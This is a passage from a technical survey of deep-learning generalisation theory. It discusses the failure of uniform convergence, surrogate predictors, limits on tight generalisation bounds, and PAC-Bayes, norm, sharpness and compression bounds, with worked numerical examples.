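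The results depended strongly on the batch size. With batches of 32, the bounds fell as $m^{-0.23}$, though the test error fell faster, as $m^{-0.44}$. At a fixed sample size of 16,384, reducing the batch size lowered the test error slightly but raised the bounds by about two orders of magnitude. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that smaller batches add noise to the weights, which increases their norms without harming prediction.

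These experiments do not show that the tightest bound is vacuous on MNIST. Showing this would require a mirrored version of the training set that is as probable as the original but that the network misclassifies, and digits have no obvious symmetry that would supply one. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks nevertheless resemble their linear classifier, with one part of the output giving a simple decision boundary and another adding small fluctuations specific to the training set. This might explain why some of the best numerical bounds apply only to compressed or randomised networks, since either change could suppress the fluctuations.

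### Objections to the result

The failure depends on bounding the gap in both directions. The linear classifier does well on new data and badly on $S'$, but a guarantee only has to rule out hypotheses that do well on the training data and badly on new data. If $\mathcal H_\delta$ contains only hypotheses with true error at most $\epsilon$, then $L_D(h)-L_S(h)$ is at most $\epsilon$ for all of them on any dataset, so a one-sided bound can be small. But this derivation assumes that the true errors are small, which the bound was supposed to explain.

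Nagarajan and Kolter point out that existing methods bound both directions and are not easy to make one-sided. Researchers usually state PAC-Bayes bounds in one direction, but applying such a bound to a single network requires a further step that removes the randomness. In the linear example, the bound is still large for two common versions of this step, at least about 0.22 for one and close to 1 for the other.

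Another objection is that the examples are artificial. *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy* (2021) attributes the failure on the spheres to the choice of dataset and to the architecture, which biases the network towards using an input's direction instead of its distance from the centre. The paper questions whether the result matters for more realistic data, where direction carries information about the class. Nagarajan and Kolter themselves found that the effect depends on the radii. When the outer sphere had a radius of 2, the network classified both the test data and the moved points perfectly, so the proof no longer applied.

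They reply, informally, that bounds used in practice may still fail there, because theorists rarely know the exact distribution and so need bounds that cover many distributions at once. Even when the spheres are far apart, the decision boundary may have small bends between them, and another pair of spheres could lie within those bends. A bound that also covers that second distribution would be vacuous.

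Explicit regularisation might also rescue the bounds. For example, Nagarajan and Kolter state that uniform convergence may still work for gradient descent with weight decay. However, Zhang and colleagues' networks generalised without regularisation, so a bound for regularised training would not explain those results.

The class of hypotheses can also depend on the sample. *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (2020) considers linear predictors that fit the current training data exactly and whose weight vectors have at most a certain length. It derives an exact expression for the largest generalisation gap among them. Requiring an exact fit excludes the combination that caused the failure above, because a classifier trained on $S$ does not fit $S'$ and so is not in the class when $S'$ is the training set. The tightest bound of Nagarajan and Kolter does not require hypotheses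 to fit the current training set.

### Surrogate predictors

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy's *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (2019) accepts that uniform convergence can fail for the learned predictor $\hat h$ and applies it to a related predictor instead. This surrogate, $Q$, behaves much like $\hat h$ but depends less closely on the training data. It may be random, in which case its error is an average. For any surrogate,

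$$\mathbb E[L_D(\hat h)-L_S(\hat h)]=\mathbb E[L_D(\hat h)-L_D(Q)]+\mathbb E[L_D(Q)-L_S(Q)]+\mathbb E[L_S(Q)-L_S(\hat h)],$$

where $\mathbb E$ averages over training samples. The equation holds because the terms that contain $Q$ cancel. On the right are the difference in true error between $\hat h$ and the surrogate, the surrogate's own generalisation gap, and the surrogate's extra training error. Uniform convergence has to bound only the surrogate's gap, and other arguments can deal with the rest.

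In the linear example, one possible surrogate keeps $w_1$ and sets $w_2$ to zero. It uses only the signal, so it makes no mistakes on training or new data. The whole gap then comes from the difference in true error between the original classifier and the surrogate, which is about 0.00003 by the direct calculation above. Nagarajan and Kolter had considered this simplified classifier and objected that a bound for it does not fully explain why the original generalises. The decomposition supplies the missing step through a calculation about noise rather than through uniform convergence.

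Negrea and colleagues give a more general method, which removes some of the information about the training set. They illustrate it with a discrete version of the learner that errs at $-x$. The inputs are strings of $2d$ random bits, and a fixed rule labels them. The learner returns the correct rule, except that it mislabels the opposite of each training string (the string with every bit flipped) unless that opposite is also in the training set. With $n$ training strings, the true error is at most $n/2^{2d}$, but uniform convergence fails because the set of opposite strings is as likely to be drawn as the training set.

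The surrogate forgets the first $k$ bits of each training string. To classify an input, it redraws those bits at random, keeps the others, and applies the learner to the resulting dataset. On average, its true error is the same as the learner's, because the redrawn strings have the same distribution as the originals. But it now gets the opposite of a training string wrong only if the redrawn bits happen to match the forgotten ones, apart from rare coincidences with other strings. This has a probability of $2^{-k}$. Its error on the set of opposite strings therefore falls from nearly 1 to about $2^{-k}$, and the class of surrogates has uniform convergence once $k$ is large enough. The resulting bound on the learner's expected gap is

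$$(n-1)2^{-2d}+2\sqrt{\ln 2}\;\sqrt{n}\,\sqrt{(2d-k)n+1}\;2^{-k}.$$

For 1,000 training strings of 100 bits, the bound is vacuous if the surrogate forgets 10 bits of each string. It is 0.014 if the surrogate forgets 20 bits and 0.000013 if it forgets 30.

The method becomes circular if the surrogate forgets too little or too much about the training set. A surrogate that forgets nothing is identical to $\hat h$, so its gap is the gap to be explained. A surrogate that forgets the entire training set has the same expected error on training data as on new data, and both equal the expected true error of $\hat h$. Its expected training error therefore exceeds that of $\hat h$ by the whole expected gap. A useful surrogate lies between these extremes, and we must be able to bound its training error separately.

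The method also works for linear regression with noisy labels and more features than examples, which is a less artificial problem. Many weight vectors fit such data exactly, and the learner picks the shortest. Negrea and colleagues prove that uniform convergence fails for this learner. For any class that contains the learned predictor with probability above 2/3, the expected worst-case gap cannot stay at or below 1.5 times the noise variance as the sample grows. Yet under suitable conditions, the predictor's true error approaches the noise variance, which is the lowest error possible.

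The surrogate for this problem is the predictor that the same method would return if the labels had no noise. It fits the noiseless labels exactly, so its squared error on the actual labels is the average squared noise. This extra training error approaches the noise variance, and the other two terms approach zero. The conditions, which Bartlett and co-authors had identified, require roughly that the inputs vary strongly in a few directions and weakly in very many others. An early version of the paper claimed a slightly weaker requirement, but Alexander Tsigler found an error, and the corrected proof uses the conditions above.

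In both examples, finding the surrogate required detailed knowledge of the distribution and of what the learner does with noise. Choosing a surrogate in the same way for a deep network trained on photographs would require first knowing which parts of the network are noise.

### Stability on typical data

Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, instead treat Nagarajan and Kolter's result as a strong reason to give up uniform convergence, and turn to stability. They propose that gradient descent generalises when the gradients of different examples point in similar directions. When many examples contribute to an update in the same direction, replacing one of them hardly changes it, so the final hypothesis does not depend much on any single example.

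Their toy dataset has four examples. Each has its own feature, and all four share another feature that predicts the label. The average gradient is four times as strong for the shared feature as for any individual one, so training relies mainly on the shared feature, which also works for new examples. Without the shared feature, training has to fit each example separately and learns nothing useful about new ones. The same model and algorithm are therefore stable on the dataset with the shared feature but unstable on the one without it.

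Stability also explains the linear classifier's success when averaged over typical data. Replacing a training example with another lowers the original's score from about 36 to about 4, but the classifier still labels the original correctly except with a probability of about 0.00003. Uniform stability, which considers the worst possible test point, fails as badly as uniform convergence. A copy of the original example with its noise negated scores about $-28$ before the replacement and about 4 after it, so replacing one training example turns a certain mistake into a correct answer.

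## Limits on bounds that ignore the algorithm or the distribution

Nagarajan and Kolter's result concerns only proofs by uniform convergence, so a different kind of formula might still work, such as one based on the margins or weights of the trained network. The same-bound argument does not rule out such formulas either. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves that no formula of this kind can be accurate for every algorithm and every distribution if the hypothesis class is too rich for the sample.

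### Tight bounds and estimators

Many published bounds have the form

$$L_D(\mathcal A(S))\le L_S(\mathcal A(S))+C(\mathcal A(S),S),$$

where $C$ is a complexity measure calculated from the returned hypothesis $\mathcal A(S)$ and the training set. The bound is tight if its two sides are close with high probability. It is uniformly tight if it is tight for every combination of algorithm and distribution. Yiding Jiang and co-authors had tested more than a dozen such measures on trained networks in 2020, and none was uniformly tight.

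A held-out test set also gives an accurate estimate of true error, but it requires extra data. Gastpar and colleagues treat this estimate as a measurement made after training that gives little insight into why an algorithm generalises.

They state their results in terms of estimability. A class $H$ is estimable with accuracy $\epsilon$, failure probability $\delta$ and sample size $m$ if there is a function $E$ such that

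$$\Pr_{S}\big[\,|E(\mathcal A(S),S)-L_D(\mathcal A(S))|<\epsilon\,\big]\ge 1-\delta$$

for every algorithm $\mathcal A$ that returns members of $H$ and every realisable distribution $D$, meaning one for which some hypothesis in $H$ has zero true error. For these distributions, estimators and uniformly tight bounds are nearly the same thing. A tight bound is itself an accurate estimate, and adding $\epsilon$ to an accurate estimate gives an upper bound that exceeds the true error by at most $2\epsilon$.

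One definition of an overparameterised setting uses a hypothesis class and a list of realisable distributions rather than a parameter count. A distribution is picked at random from the list, and the setting is overparameterised if no algorithm given $m$ examples from that distribution achieves a true error below $\alpha$ with probability at least $1-\beta$. This happens, for instance, when the list contains every labelling of a shattered set and the sample covers at most half of that set, because the training data then leave too many labels undetermined.

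### When the bound uses only the data and the hypothesis

The class of all labellings of four equally likely inputs, $x_1$ to $x_4$, has sixteen members. If the training set contains $x_1$ with label $+$ and $x_3$ with label $-$, four of these labellings fit it, because the data do not determine the labels of $x_2$ and $x_4$.

A lucky learner has the true labelling built in and returns it whenever it fits the data, so its true error is 0. A random learner picks one of the four labellings that fit the data, each with equal probability. Its true error is 0, 1/4 or 1/2, and averages 1/4.

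Now suppose that coin tosses decide the true labelling. The lucky learner is then also equally likely to return any of the four labellings that fit. An estimator that receives only the training set and the returned hypothesis therefore cannot determine which learner was used.

With more inputs, the random learner's true error is almost always close to its average. If there are 1,000 inputs and the training set covers 500, the random learner guesses the other 500 labels and gets about 250 wrong, so its true error is about 1/4, while the lucky learner's is still 0. To be within 1/8 of the truth, an estimate must be below 1/8 for the lucky learner and above about 1/8 for the random one. Since the estimator receives the same information equally often in both cases, its two success rates add up to at most about 100 per cent, so it fails at least about half the time for one of the learners.

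Gastpar and colleagues prove this for any class with a large VC dimension $d$ and any sample of $m\le d/2$ examples. The unavoidable error is about

$$\frac{d-m}{4d},$$

which is 1/8 when $m=d/2$ and approaches 1/4 for much smaller samples. They describe this as a failure on at least 49 per cent of combinations of algorithm and distribution, but the share depends on which combinations one counts. In the example, an estimator that always answers 1/4 is accurate for nearly every random learner and fails only for the lucky ones.

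A valid upper bound has to hold for the random learner, so it must nearly always be at least about 1/4. The lucky learner produces the same pairs of training set and hypothesis just as often, so its bound is also nearly always at least about 1/4, even though this learner makes no mistakes. This extends the same-bound argument to formulas that use the learned hypothesis.

Gastpar and colleagues believe the theorem applies to VC and Rademacher bounds, to bounds based on norms, margins or the sharpness of the minimum, and to PAC-Bayes bounds with a fixed prior. They accept that others may classify some of these differently.

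A margin bound can be large even when the learner's true error is zero. In one example, the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in 1,000 dimensions, a flat boundary through the centre determines the labels, and the learner returns exactly that boundary whenever it fits the training data. About 95 per cent of the inputs lie within 0.06 of the boundary, so the smallest margin in the training set is close to zero and the bound is large.

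### When the bound also uses the algorithm

Knowing the algorithm can make its true error easier to estimate. For example, if an algorithm always returns the same hypothesis, its training error accurately estimates its true error. But such an algorithm learns nothing, and Gastpar and colleagues show that the true error of algorithms that do learn can be much harder to estimate.

Their example uses parity functions, each of which adds up a fixed subset of an input's bits and outputs 1 if the total is odd and 0 if it is even. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. So if a parity function determines the labels and all inputs are equally likely, a learner that returns a parity function has a true error of either 0 or 1/2.

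Suppose the inputs have three bits and the training examples are 110 and 011, both with label 1. Exactly two parity functions fit. One uses only the second bit, and the other uses the first and third. A learner that avoids the first bit where possible returns the function that uses only the second bit. That function's true error is 0 if it is the correct one and 1/2 if the other is. The learner and the data are the same in both cases, so an error estimate based on both is also the same, and it must be off by at least 1/4 in one of the cases.

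A third example, 100, would show which function is correct. The theorem therefore covers only samples with fewer examples than each input has bits. It applies to learners with a linear bias, which, given $m$ examples, favour a set of $2^m$ parity functions closed under addition modulo 2 and return one of them whenever one fits the examples. In the three-bit example, these are the four functions that ignore the first bit. For any such learner and any estimator, there is a parity function for which the estimate is off by at least 1/4 with probability above 0.14. If the learner uses no randomness and has at least six examples, the probability is above 0.32.

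The estimates get worse with more labels. With eleven labels instead of two, the learner's true error is either 0 or 10/11, and the estimate is off by at least 5/11, or about 0.45, with probability above 0.4. Choosing between the two values by coin toss would fail half the time, so even the best estimator does little better than guessing.

The general theorem involves two groups of distributions that often produce identical samples. The learner has a true error below $\epsilon$ on the first group, but no learner can do well on both. When a sample could have come from either group, the learner's hypothesis may have a true error below $\epsilon$ under one distribution and at least $\alpha$ under another. No single estimate of the true error can be within $(\alpha-\epsilon)/2$ of both values. This unavoidable estimation error grows as the learner does better on the first group, because $\epsilon$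 gets smaller.

However, an algorithm's true error is no easier to estimate when the algorithm learns badly. With two labels, reversing all of a learner's predictions makes it do badly on the group it used to favour, but its true error remains just as hard to estimate.

Networks can represent parity functions, and Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon proved that SGD can learn a suitable subset of them with specific architectures. The theorem is therefore relevant to at least some networks, but their result does not show that it applies to standard image classifiers.

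### What each kind of information permits

The theorems concern classes that are too rich for the sample. What is possible there depends on what the bound may use:

| Information the bound may use | What is possible | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Training set, returned hypothesis and class | No bound is tight for every algorithm and distribution | VC, Rademacher, norm and margin bounds |
| The algorithm as well | A bound can be tight for some algorithms, but not for those that learn certain groups of distributions well | Uniform stability |
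| The algorithm and the distribution | A bound can be tight | Bounds on how much information the hypothesis contains about the sample |

Effective capacity belongs in the middle row because $\mathrm{EC}(\mathcal A)$ depends on the algorithm but not on the distribution. Even if we could calculate it exactly, a bound based on it and the training set would be loose on some distributions for any learner the trade-off covers.

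A tight bound of the kind in the last row is interesting only if it also explains why learning succeeded, because anyone who knew both the algorithm and the distribution completely could calculate the true error. Gastpar and colleagues note that some information-theoretic bounds are hard to compute accurately. Others can be computed accurately but do not show which properties of the algorithm and distribution made learning succeed, so they are about as informative as a held-out test set.

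Gastpar and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a bound for overparameterised models state which distributions it is meant for, or make an assumption about the algorithm that rules out the trade-off. They argue that such assumptions are often present but unstated. For example, the PAC-Bayes bound published for MNIST in 2017 gives a useful value only if SGD finds a flat minimum close to its starting point.

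### Least-norm interpolation

Bartlett and Long (2020), in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, had already found a similar limit for a single algorithm. That algorithm, least-norm interpolation, is the linear regression method that Negrea and colleagues studied. It fits noisy data exactly, using the shortest weight vector that does so. Its excess error is its squared error on new data minus the lowest possible squared error.

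Their theorem covers any upper bound on the excess error that depends only on the learned predictor, the number of examples and the permitted probability of failure, provided the bound holds for a broad set of distributions and does not grow too quickly with the sample size. For some ordinary distributions with Gaussian inputs, the excess error shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt m$ with high probability, yet for most sample sizes the bound stays above a fixed positive constant with probability at least 1/2.

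The proof compares a continuous input distribution, under which no input occurs twice, with a distribution over a finite list of inputs, some of which occur several times in the training set. Least-norm interpolation gives the same result if we merge repeated inputs and average their labels. Bartlett and Long choose the noise so that, after this merging, samples from the finite list are indistinguishable from samples from the continuous distribution.

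The predictor does badly on the finite list. If the list has as many inputs as there are training examples, about 37 per cent of the inputs occur exactly once in the training set, and the predictor reproduces their noisy labels. When one of these inputs comes up again, the predictor's expected squared error is twice the noise variance, whereas the best predictor's error equals the noise variance. Under the continuous distribution, training inputs never come up again, so copying their noise can be harmless. The bound has to be large enough for the finite list, which makes it too large for the continuous distribution.

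Merging repeated examples leaves about 63 per cent of the original number in this case, so the theorem needs a condition on how the bound changes with sample size. The theorem does not cover bounds that also depend on the training inputs, since the repeats could affect their values.

The result holds however the bound was derived and concerns only one-sided guarantees, so it avoids the objection that the failure Nagarajan and Kolter showed depends on bounding the generalisation gap in both directions. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves that one-sided uniform convergence can also fail in linear regression.

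Gastpar and colleagues first described their results as more general and stronger than Bartlett and Long's. In the 2024 conference version of *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, they still call their results stronger in important ways but add that the two sets are "technically incomparable".

### How far the theorems reach

Uniform tightness is a stricter standard than a theorist needs to explain why SGD works on photographs, because it also requires a bound to be tight for learners that happen to do well on random labellings. The theorems show that a bound must be loose in some cases, but it may still be tight for a particular network and dataset. Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that uniform tightness may not matter in practice, because researchers can check directly whether a bound is tight for a trained model.

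They also accept that their definition of overparameterisation may not fit the cases of interest. Natural data may come from a narrow set of distributions. If a network reliably learns every distribution in that set, the setting is not overparameterised by their definition, however many parameters the network has.

In *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?* (2025), Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues point out that if one learner is accurate on every distribution in a collection, every algorithm has a tight bound on that collection. For instance, if we know how the inputs are distributed, we can train the accurate learner on the same data as another algorithm and estimate that algorithm's error from how often the two hypotheses disagree. This does not explain why the accurate learner itself succeeds, because comparing it with itself always gives an estimate of zero.

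The 2025 work also shows that tight bounds can be impossible even when an estimator must succeed only on average over a fixed collection of distributions, rather than on every distribution. One theorem considers learners that return a hypothesis from a favoured set whenever one in that set fits the data. If a class has a large VC dimension $d$ and the sample has at most $\sqrt d/10$ examples, there is a favoured set and a collection of distributions for which every estimator is off by at least 1/4 with probability at least 1/6.

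This requires a very small sample relative to the VC dimension $d$. For the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, $d$ would have to be at least 250 billion, whereas Zhang and colleagues' small Inception network had 1.6 million parameters. The case of samples much larger than $\sqrt d$ but much smaller than $d$ remains open.

Another theorem, which does not depend on VC dimension, applies when the learner favours a set of roughly $2^m$ functions, any two of which agree on about half of all inputs, as parity functions do. Estimates are then off by nearly 1/4 with probability at least 0.16. The theorem may not apply to a learner with a narrower bias.

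Gastpar and colleagues also show that an algorithm has a tight bound if it is stable enough on the collection. Stability here means that removing several training examples hardly changes the true error. We can therefore set some examples aside, train on the rest and use the error on the set-aside examples to estimate the true error of the hypothesis trained on all the examples. But this estimate works in the same way as a held-out test set, so a tight bound does not necessarily explain why the algorithm generalises.

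Gastpar and colleagues also relate tight bounds to the conditional variance of the true error, which measures how much the true error can vary once the sample is known. In the three-bit parity example, if the two functions are equally likely, the true error is 0 or 1/2 with equal probability, so the variance is 1/16. *Generalization Bounds via Vector-Valued $L_p$ Correlation $V_\alpha$* (2026) describes their result as showing that tight bounds exist if and only if this variance is small. This condition nearly restates the problem, because a small variance means that the sample nearly determines the true error. In their slides, they still list as an open question whether a single quantity is both necessary and sufficient for a tight bound.

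Ebtekar and colleagues argue that if a bound has to assume something about the distribution, that assumption cannot come from the data alone. Suppose that an unknown function maps integers from 0 to 18 to integers in the same range, and that it maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The obvious guess, $f(x)=x$, maps 0 to 0, but $f(x)=x^3-4x^2-6x+9$, taken modulo 19, fits the three known values equally well and maps 0 to 9.

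The obvious guess belongs to the class of straight lines modulo 19, which has 361 members. The cubic belongs to a class of the same size, in which every function starts with $x^3-4x^2$ and only the last two coefficients vary. A bound based on the number of hypotheses is the same for both classes, so it gives no reason to prefer the straight lines.

Using experience with earlier problems to predict the next one also requires an assumption about how the problems are related. Ebtekar and colleagues propose favouring predictions that a short program could produce from the information already available. No computer can carry out this method exactly, so they offer it as an ideal rather than a practical algorithm.

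## Complexity measures that use the training data

Ebtekar and colleagues' straight lines and cubics have the same bound because a counting bound treats all hypotheses in a class alike. A bound can also treat hypotheses differently, as long as the differences are fixed before anyone sees the training data. The bound's value then depends on which hypothesis training returns, and therefore on the labels.

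### Weighted hypotheses

Suppose each hypothesis $h$ in a finite or countably infinite class has a weight $P(h)$, and the weights add up to at most 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true error of a hypothesis fixed in advance exceeds its training error by $\epsilon$ or more with probability at most $e^{-2m\epsilon^2}$. The earlier proof for finite classes used the same $\epsilon$ for every hypothesis. This time, choose a separate $\epsilon$ for each one, so that its probability of failure is $\delta P(h)$. These probabilities add up to at most $\delta$, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ every $h$ in the class satisfies

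$$L_D(h)\le L_S(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}+\ln\frac1\delta}{2m}}.$$

The theorem holds for any choice of weights. Whichever class gets most of the weight, the straight lines or the cubics, has the smaller bound.

Expressed in bits, a hypothesis with weight $2^{-b}$ takes $b$ bits, and at most $2^b$ hypotheses take $b$ bits or fewer. The chance that any of these reproduces random binary labels on $m$ distinct inputs is at most $2^{b-m}$. So, whatever the weights, with probability above 0.999 any hypothesis that fits 1,000 random labels takes more than 990 bits. Its bound is then at least 0.58, which is vacuous. A hypothesis that fits structured labels may take far fewer bits.

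### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds extend this idea from single hypotheses to probability distributions over hypotheses. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) The prior $P$ is a distribution fixed before the data arrive. The posterior $Q$ is a distribution that may depend on the data, and it need not follow from the prior by Bayes' rule. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far $Q$ departs from $P$:

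$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_h Q(h)\ln\frac{Q(h)}{P(h)}.$$

It is zero if the two distributions are the same and large if $Q$ concentrates on hypotheses with little prior weight. Dividing it by $\ln 2$ converts it from nats to bits.

Let $L_S(Q)$ and $L_D(Q)$ be the average training error and true error of hypotheses drawn from $Q$. The standard bound, in the form that Valle-Pérez and Louis give in their review, holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ for every $Q$ at once:

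$$\mathrm{kl}\big(L_S(Q)\,\|\,L_D(Q)\big)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln(2m/\delta)}{m-1},$$

where $\mathrm{kl}(a\,\|\,b)=a\ln\frac ab+(1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}$ compares two error rates. If every hypothesis in $Q$ fits the training data, the left-hand side is $-\ln(1-L_D(Q))$, and the bound becomes

$$L_D(Q)\le1-\exp\!\left(-\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln(2m/\delta)}{m-1}\right).$$

### The cost of random labels

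As an example, suppose the inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to a million, all equally likely. A hypothesis labels each number plus or minus. The prior $P$ divides half its weight equally among the 1,000,001 threshold rules and the other half equally among all possible labellings. The learner picks a hypothesis at random from those that fit its 1,000 training examples, with probability proportional to prior weight. If $P(C)$ is the total prior weight of the hypotheses that fit, then $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\ln(1/P(C))$, because each of them has $1/P(C)$ times as much weight in the posterior $Q$ as in the prior.

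Suppose first that the true labels follow a threshold rule, and that the closest training inputs on either side of its cut-off are 2,000 apart. Then 2,000 threshold rules fit the data, so $P(C)$ is about 0.001, or 10 bits. Now suppose that coin tosses decide the label of every number. Almost certainly no threshold rule fits, and only one in $2^{1000}$ of all labellings does, so $P(C)$ is $2^{-1001}$, or 1,001 bits. With $\delta=0.05$, the results are:

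| True labels | Cost in bits | Bound on true error | Actual true error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold rule | 10 | 1.7 per cent | below 0.2 per cent |
| Coin tosses | 1,001 | 50.6 per cent | about 50 per cent |

Both rows use the same learner, with the same effective capacity. Given enough data, the learner can return any labelling, so the VC dimension of its reachable set is a million. The bound differs because the learner returns hypotheses with a large share of the prior weight on threshold labels.

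The example also shows why it helps to use a distribution instead of a single hypothesis. One arbitrary labelling of all the numbers takes 1,000,001 bits to specify. The posterior takes only 1,001, because it chooses the labels of the other 999,000 numbers at random.

### The marginal-likelihood bound

The marginal likelihood, $P(C)$, is the probability that a hypothesis drawn from the prior labels every training example correctly. It equals the probability of the first label, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Its negative logarithm, $-\log_2 P(C)$, is therefore a sum of bits with one term for each label. A label that the earlier examples make almost certain adds almost nothing to the sum, while a label with probability one half adds one bit.

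Valle-Pérez and Louis derived a related bound for a single hypothesis drawn from the posterior, building on David McAllester's 1998 bound for learners that fit their training data perfectly. Their bound has the same form as the one for zero training error above, but replaces $\ln(2m/\delta)$ with $\ln(m/(\delta\gamma))$, where $\gamma$ is the permitted probability of an unlucky draw. At $\gamma=0.05$, the bound for threshold labels in the example rises only from 1.7 to 2.0 per cent.

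The prior here is the distribution of functions that a network computes when its weights are random. Most earlier PAC-Bayes work on networks used distributions over the weights themselves, which give a KL divergence at least as large as the one between the corresponding distributions over functions. For example, if a hundred equally likely settings of the weights compute the same function and the posterior puts all its probability on one of them, the KL divergence over weights is larger by $\ln 100$, even though all hundred settings make the same predictions.

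They tested the bound on 19 architectures and five image datasets, with the classes merged into two and every network trained to zero error. With 10,000 training images, they corrupted an increasing share of the labels in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The bound rose with the test error and ranked the three datasets correctly. It also tracked the effect of depth on MNIST, and correctly predicted that a convolutional network would do best with average pooling, worse with max pooling and worst with no pooling. (Pooling summarises the outputs of each filter over neighbouring positions in the image.)

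On each dataset, the test error fell roughly as a power of the number of training examples, and the bound fell at a similar rate. This is because, when errors are rare, each new label adds roughly the current error rate to $\ln(1/P(C))$. If the error after $m$ examples is $bm^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, these additions sum to about $bm^{1-\alpha}/(1-\alpha)$. Dividing by $m$ gives a bound of about $1/(1-\alpha)$ times the error, which is twice the error when $\alpha=0.5$. The exact factor requires a condition on how unevenly the errors are spread over the inputs.

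The same calculation limits how much the bound explains. The bound is small when the learner would have predicted well from smaller samples, so it partly measures the generalisation it is meant to explain, as does the gap in effective model complexity. Unlike that gap, the bound doesn't require training again on random labels, and a theorem connects it to true error.

The theorem covers a learner that samples exactly from the posterior, whereas the tested networks were trained with Adam or SGD. Valle-Pérez and Louis cite experiments in which SGD came close to doing this, but the bound can't capture the effects of the optimiser. They also approximated each network by an infinitely wide one, which hides the effect of width, and then approximated the marginal likelihood. Calculation time grows with the cube of the sample size, so using more than about 100,000 examples is difficult.

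### Learning capacity

A related measure describes how the marginal likelihood changes with sample size. Chen, Chang and Chaudhari (2023), in *Learning Capacity*, borrow the idea of heat capacity from physics, with the number of samples $N$ in the role of inverse temperature. If $U(N)$ is the average test loss after training on $N$ samples, the learning capacity is

$$C(N)=-N^2\,\frac{dU}{dN}.$$

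For a test loss of $0.1+500/N$, for example, this quantity is 500. In a model whose loss is a quadratic bowl, it is half the number of parameters the data constrain.

Chen and colleagues estimated effective capacity by training 100 networks at each of about 15 sample sizes. For image classifiers trained on 50,000 examples, it was between 0.5 and 1.9 per cent of the number of weights, and for two language models it was 0.04 and 0.1 per cent. The same architecture had a lower capacity on easier synthetic tasks.

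The measure had mixed success in identifying which network predicts best. The average rank correlation between capacity and test loss was 0.40 on MNIST, 0.22 on CIFAR-10 and $-0.03$ on the text dataset WikiText-2, where 1 would mean that a lower capacity always went with a lower loss. The capacity estimate also comes from the loss on held-out data, so it summarises a learning curve that has already been measured and cannot replace a bound calculated from the training set.

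### Norms, margins and sharpness

The labels can also affect a measure through the size of the trained weights. A bound by Sanjeev Arora and co-authors (2019), for very wide networks with one hidden layer, makes this explicit. Apart from smaller terms, it limits the expected loss to

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,y^{\mathsf T}H^{-1}y}{m}},$$

where $y$ is the list of training labels and $H$ is a matrix of similarities between the training inputs. Take two inputs, each with similarity 1 to itself and 0.9 to the other. If they share a label, $y^{\mathsf T}H^{-1}y$ is $2/1.9\approx1.05$. If their labels differ, it is $2/0.1=20$. The square root of this quantity also limits how far the weights move from their initial values, so labels that separate similar inputs allow the weights to move farther. Valle-Pérez and Louis report that the measure rises with label corruption on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

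Margin bounds combine the norm of the weights with the margins on the training examples, and several are also larger for corrupted labels. But all the margin bounds for deep networks that Valle-Pérez and Louis knew of in 2020 were vacuous. Most grow exponentially with depth, and in Nagarajan and Kolter's experiments some grew with the sample size. A measure can therefore distinguish real labels from random ones and still fail to explain how well a network generalises.

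Yiding Jiang and co-authors compared more than 40 measures in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019). They varied common training settings and the width and depth of one type of convolutional network, then checked how well each measure tracked generalisation. The best was a form of sharpness, the rise in loss under the most harmful small change to the weights. Norm-based margin measures often moved in the wrong direction when the researchers changed the dropout, learning rate or optimiser.

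The comparison did not systematically vary the data, so it provides little evidence about labels. In 2020, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and co-authors varied the difficulty and size of the dataset, and found that a measure can track generalisation well on average but fail badly under some changes. Some norm and margin measures, for instance, did well when only the sample size changed. No theorem explains why the most successful form of sharpness works.

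### Bounds for randomised and compressed networks

Dziugaite and Daniel Roy's PAC-Bayes bounds of 2017 were an early breakthrough because they were not vacuous for networks trained on MNIST. Their posterior adds Gaussian noise to the trained weights, and they chose the noise to minimise the bound. A weight that can vary without harming predictions needs less precision, so it can be given more noise, which reduces the divergence between the posterior and the prior and tightens the bound. For example, if the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a weight of 0.5 adds 6.1 bits to the divergence when its posterior standard deviation is 0.01, but only 0.6 bits when it is 0.5. The bound was vacuous for noisy labels.

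These bounds apply to the average error of networks with noisy weights, not to the original network. Other bounds apply only to a compressed network. In 2018, Wenda Zhou and co-authors obtained non-vacuous but loose bounds for compressed versions of networks trained on datasets as large as ImageNet. By 2022, Sanae Lotfi and co-authors, also using compression, had guaranteed with 95 per cent confidence an error of at most 16.6 per cent on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters.

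A guarantee for a modified network can also bound the true error of the original, because their true errors differ by at most the fraction of inputs on which the two networks disagree. That fraction can be estimated from unlabelled data alone. *Bound to Disagree* (2026), for example, derives bounds in this way.

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Andrew Gordon Wilson argues that these methods also work for realistic networks. Compressed networks often perform nearly as well as the originals, and the weighted bound requires no noise. A computer stores each weight with finite precision, so a trained network is one member of a finite class. Wilson also cites bounds from 2024 and 2025 that cover language models with billions of parameters without compressing them, and bounds that become tighter as models grow.

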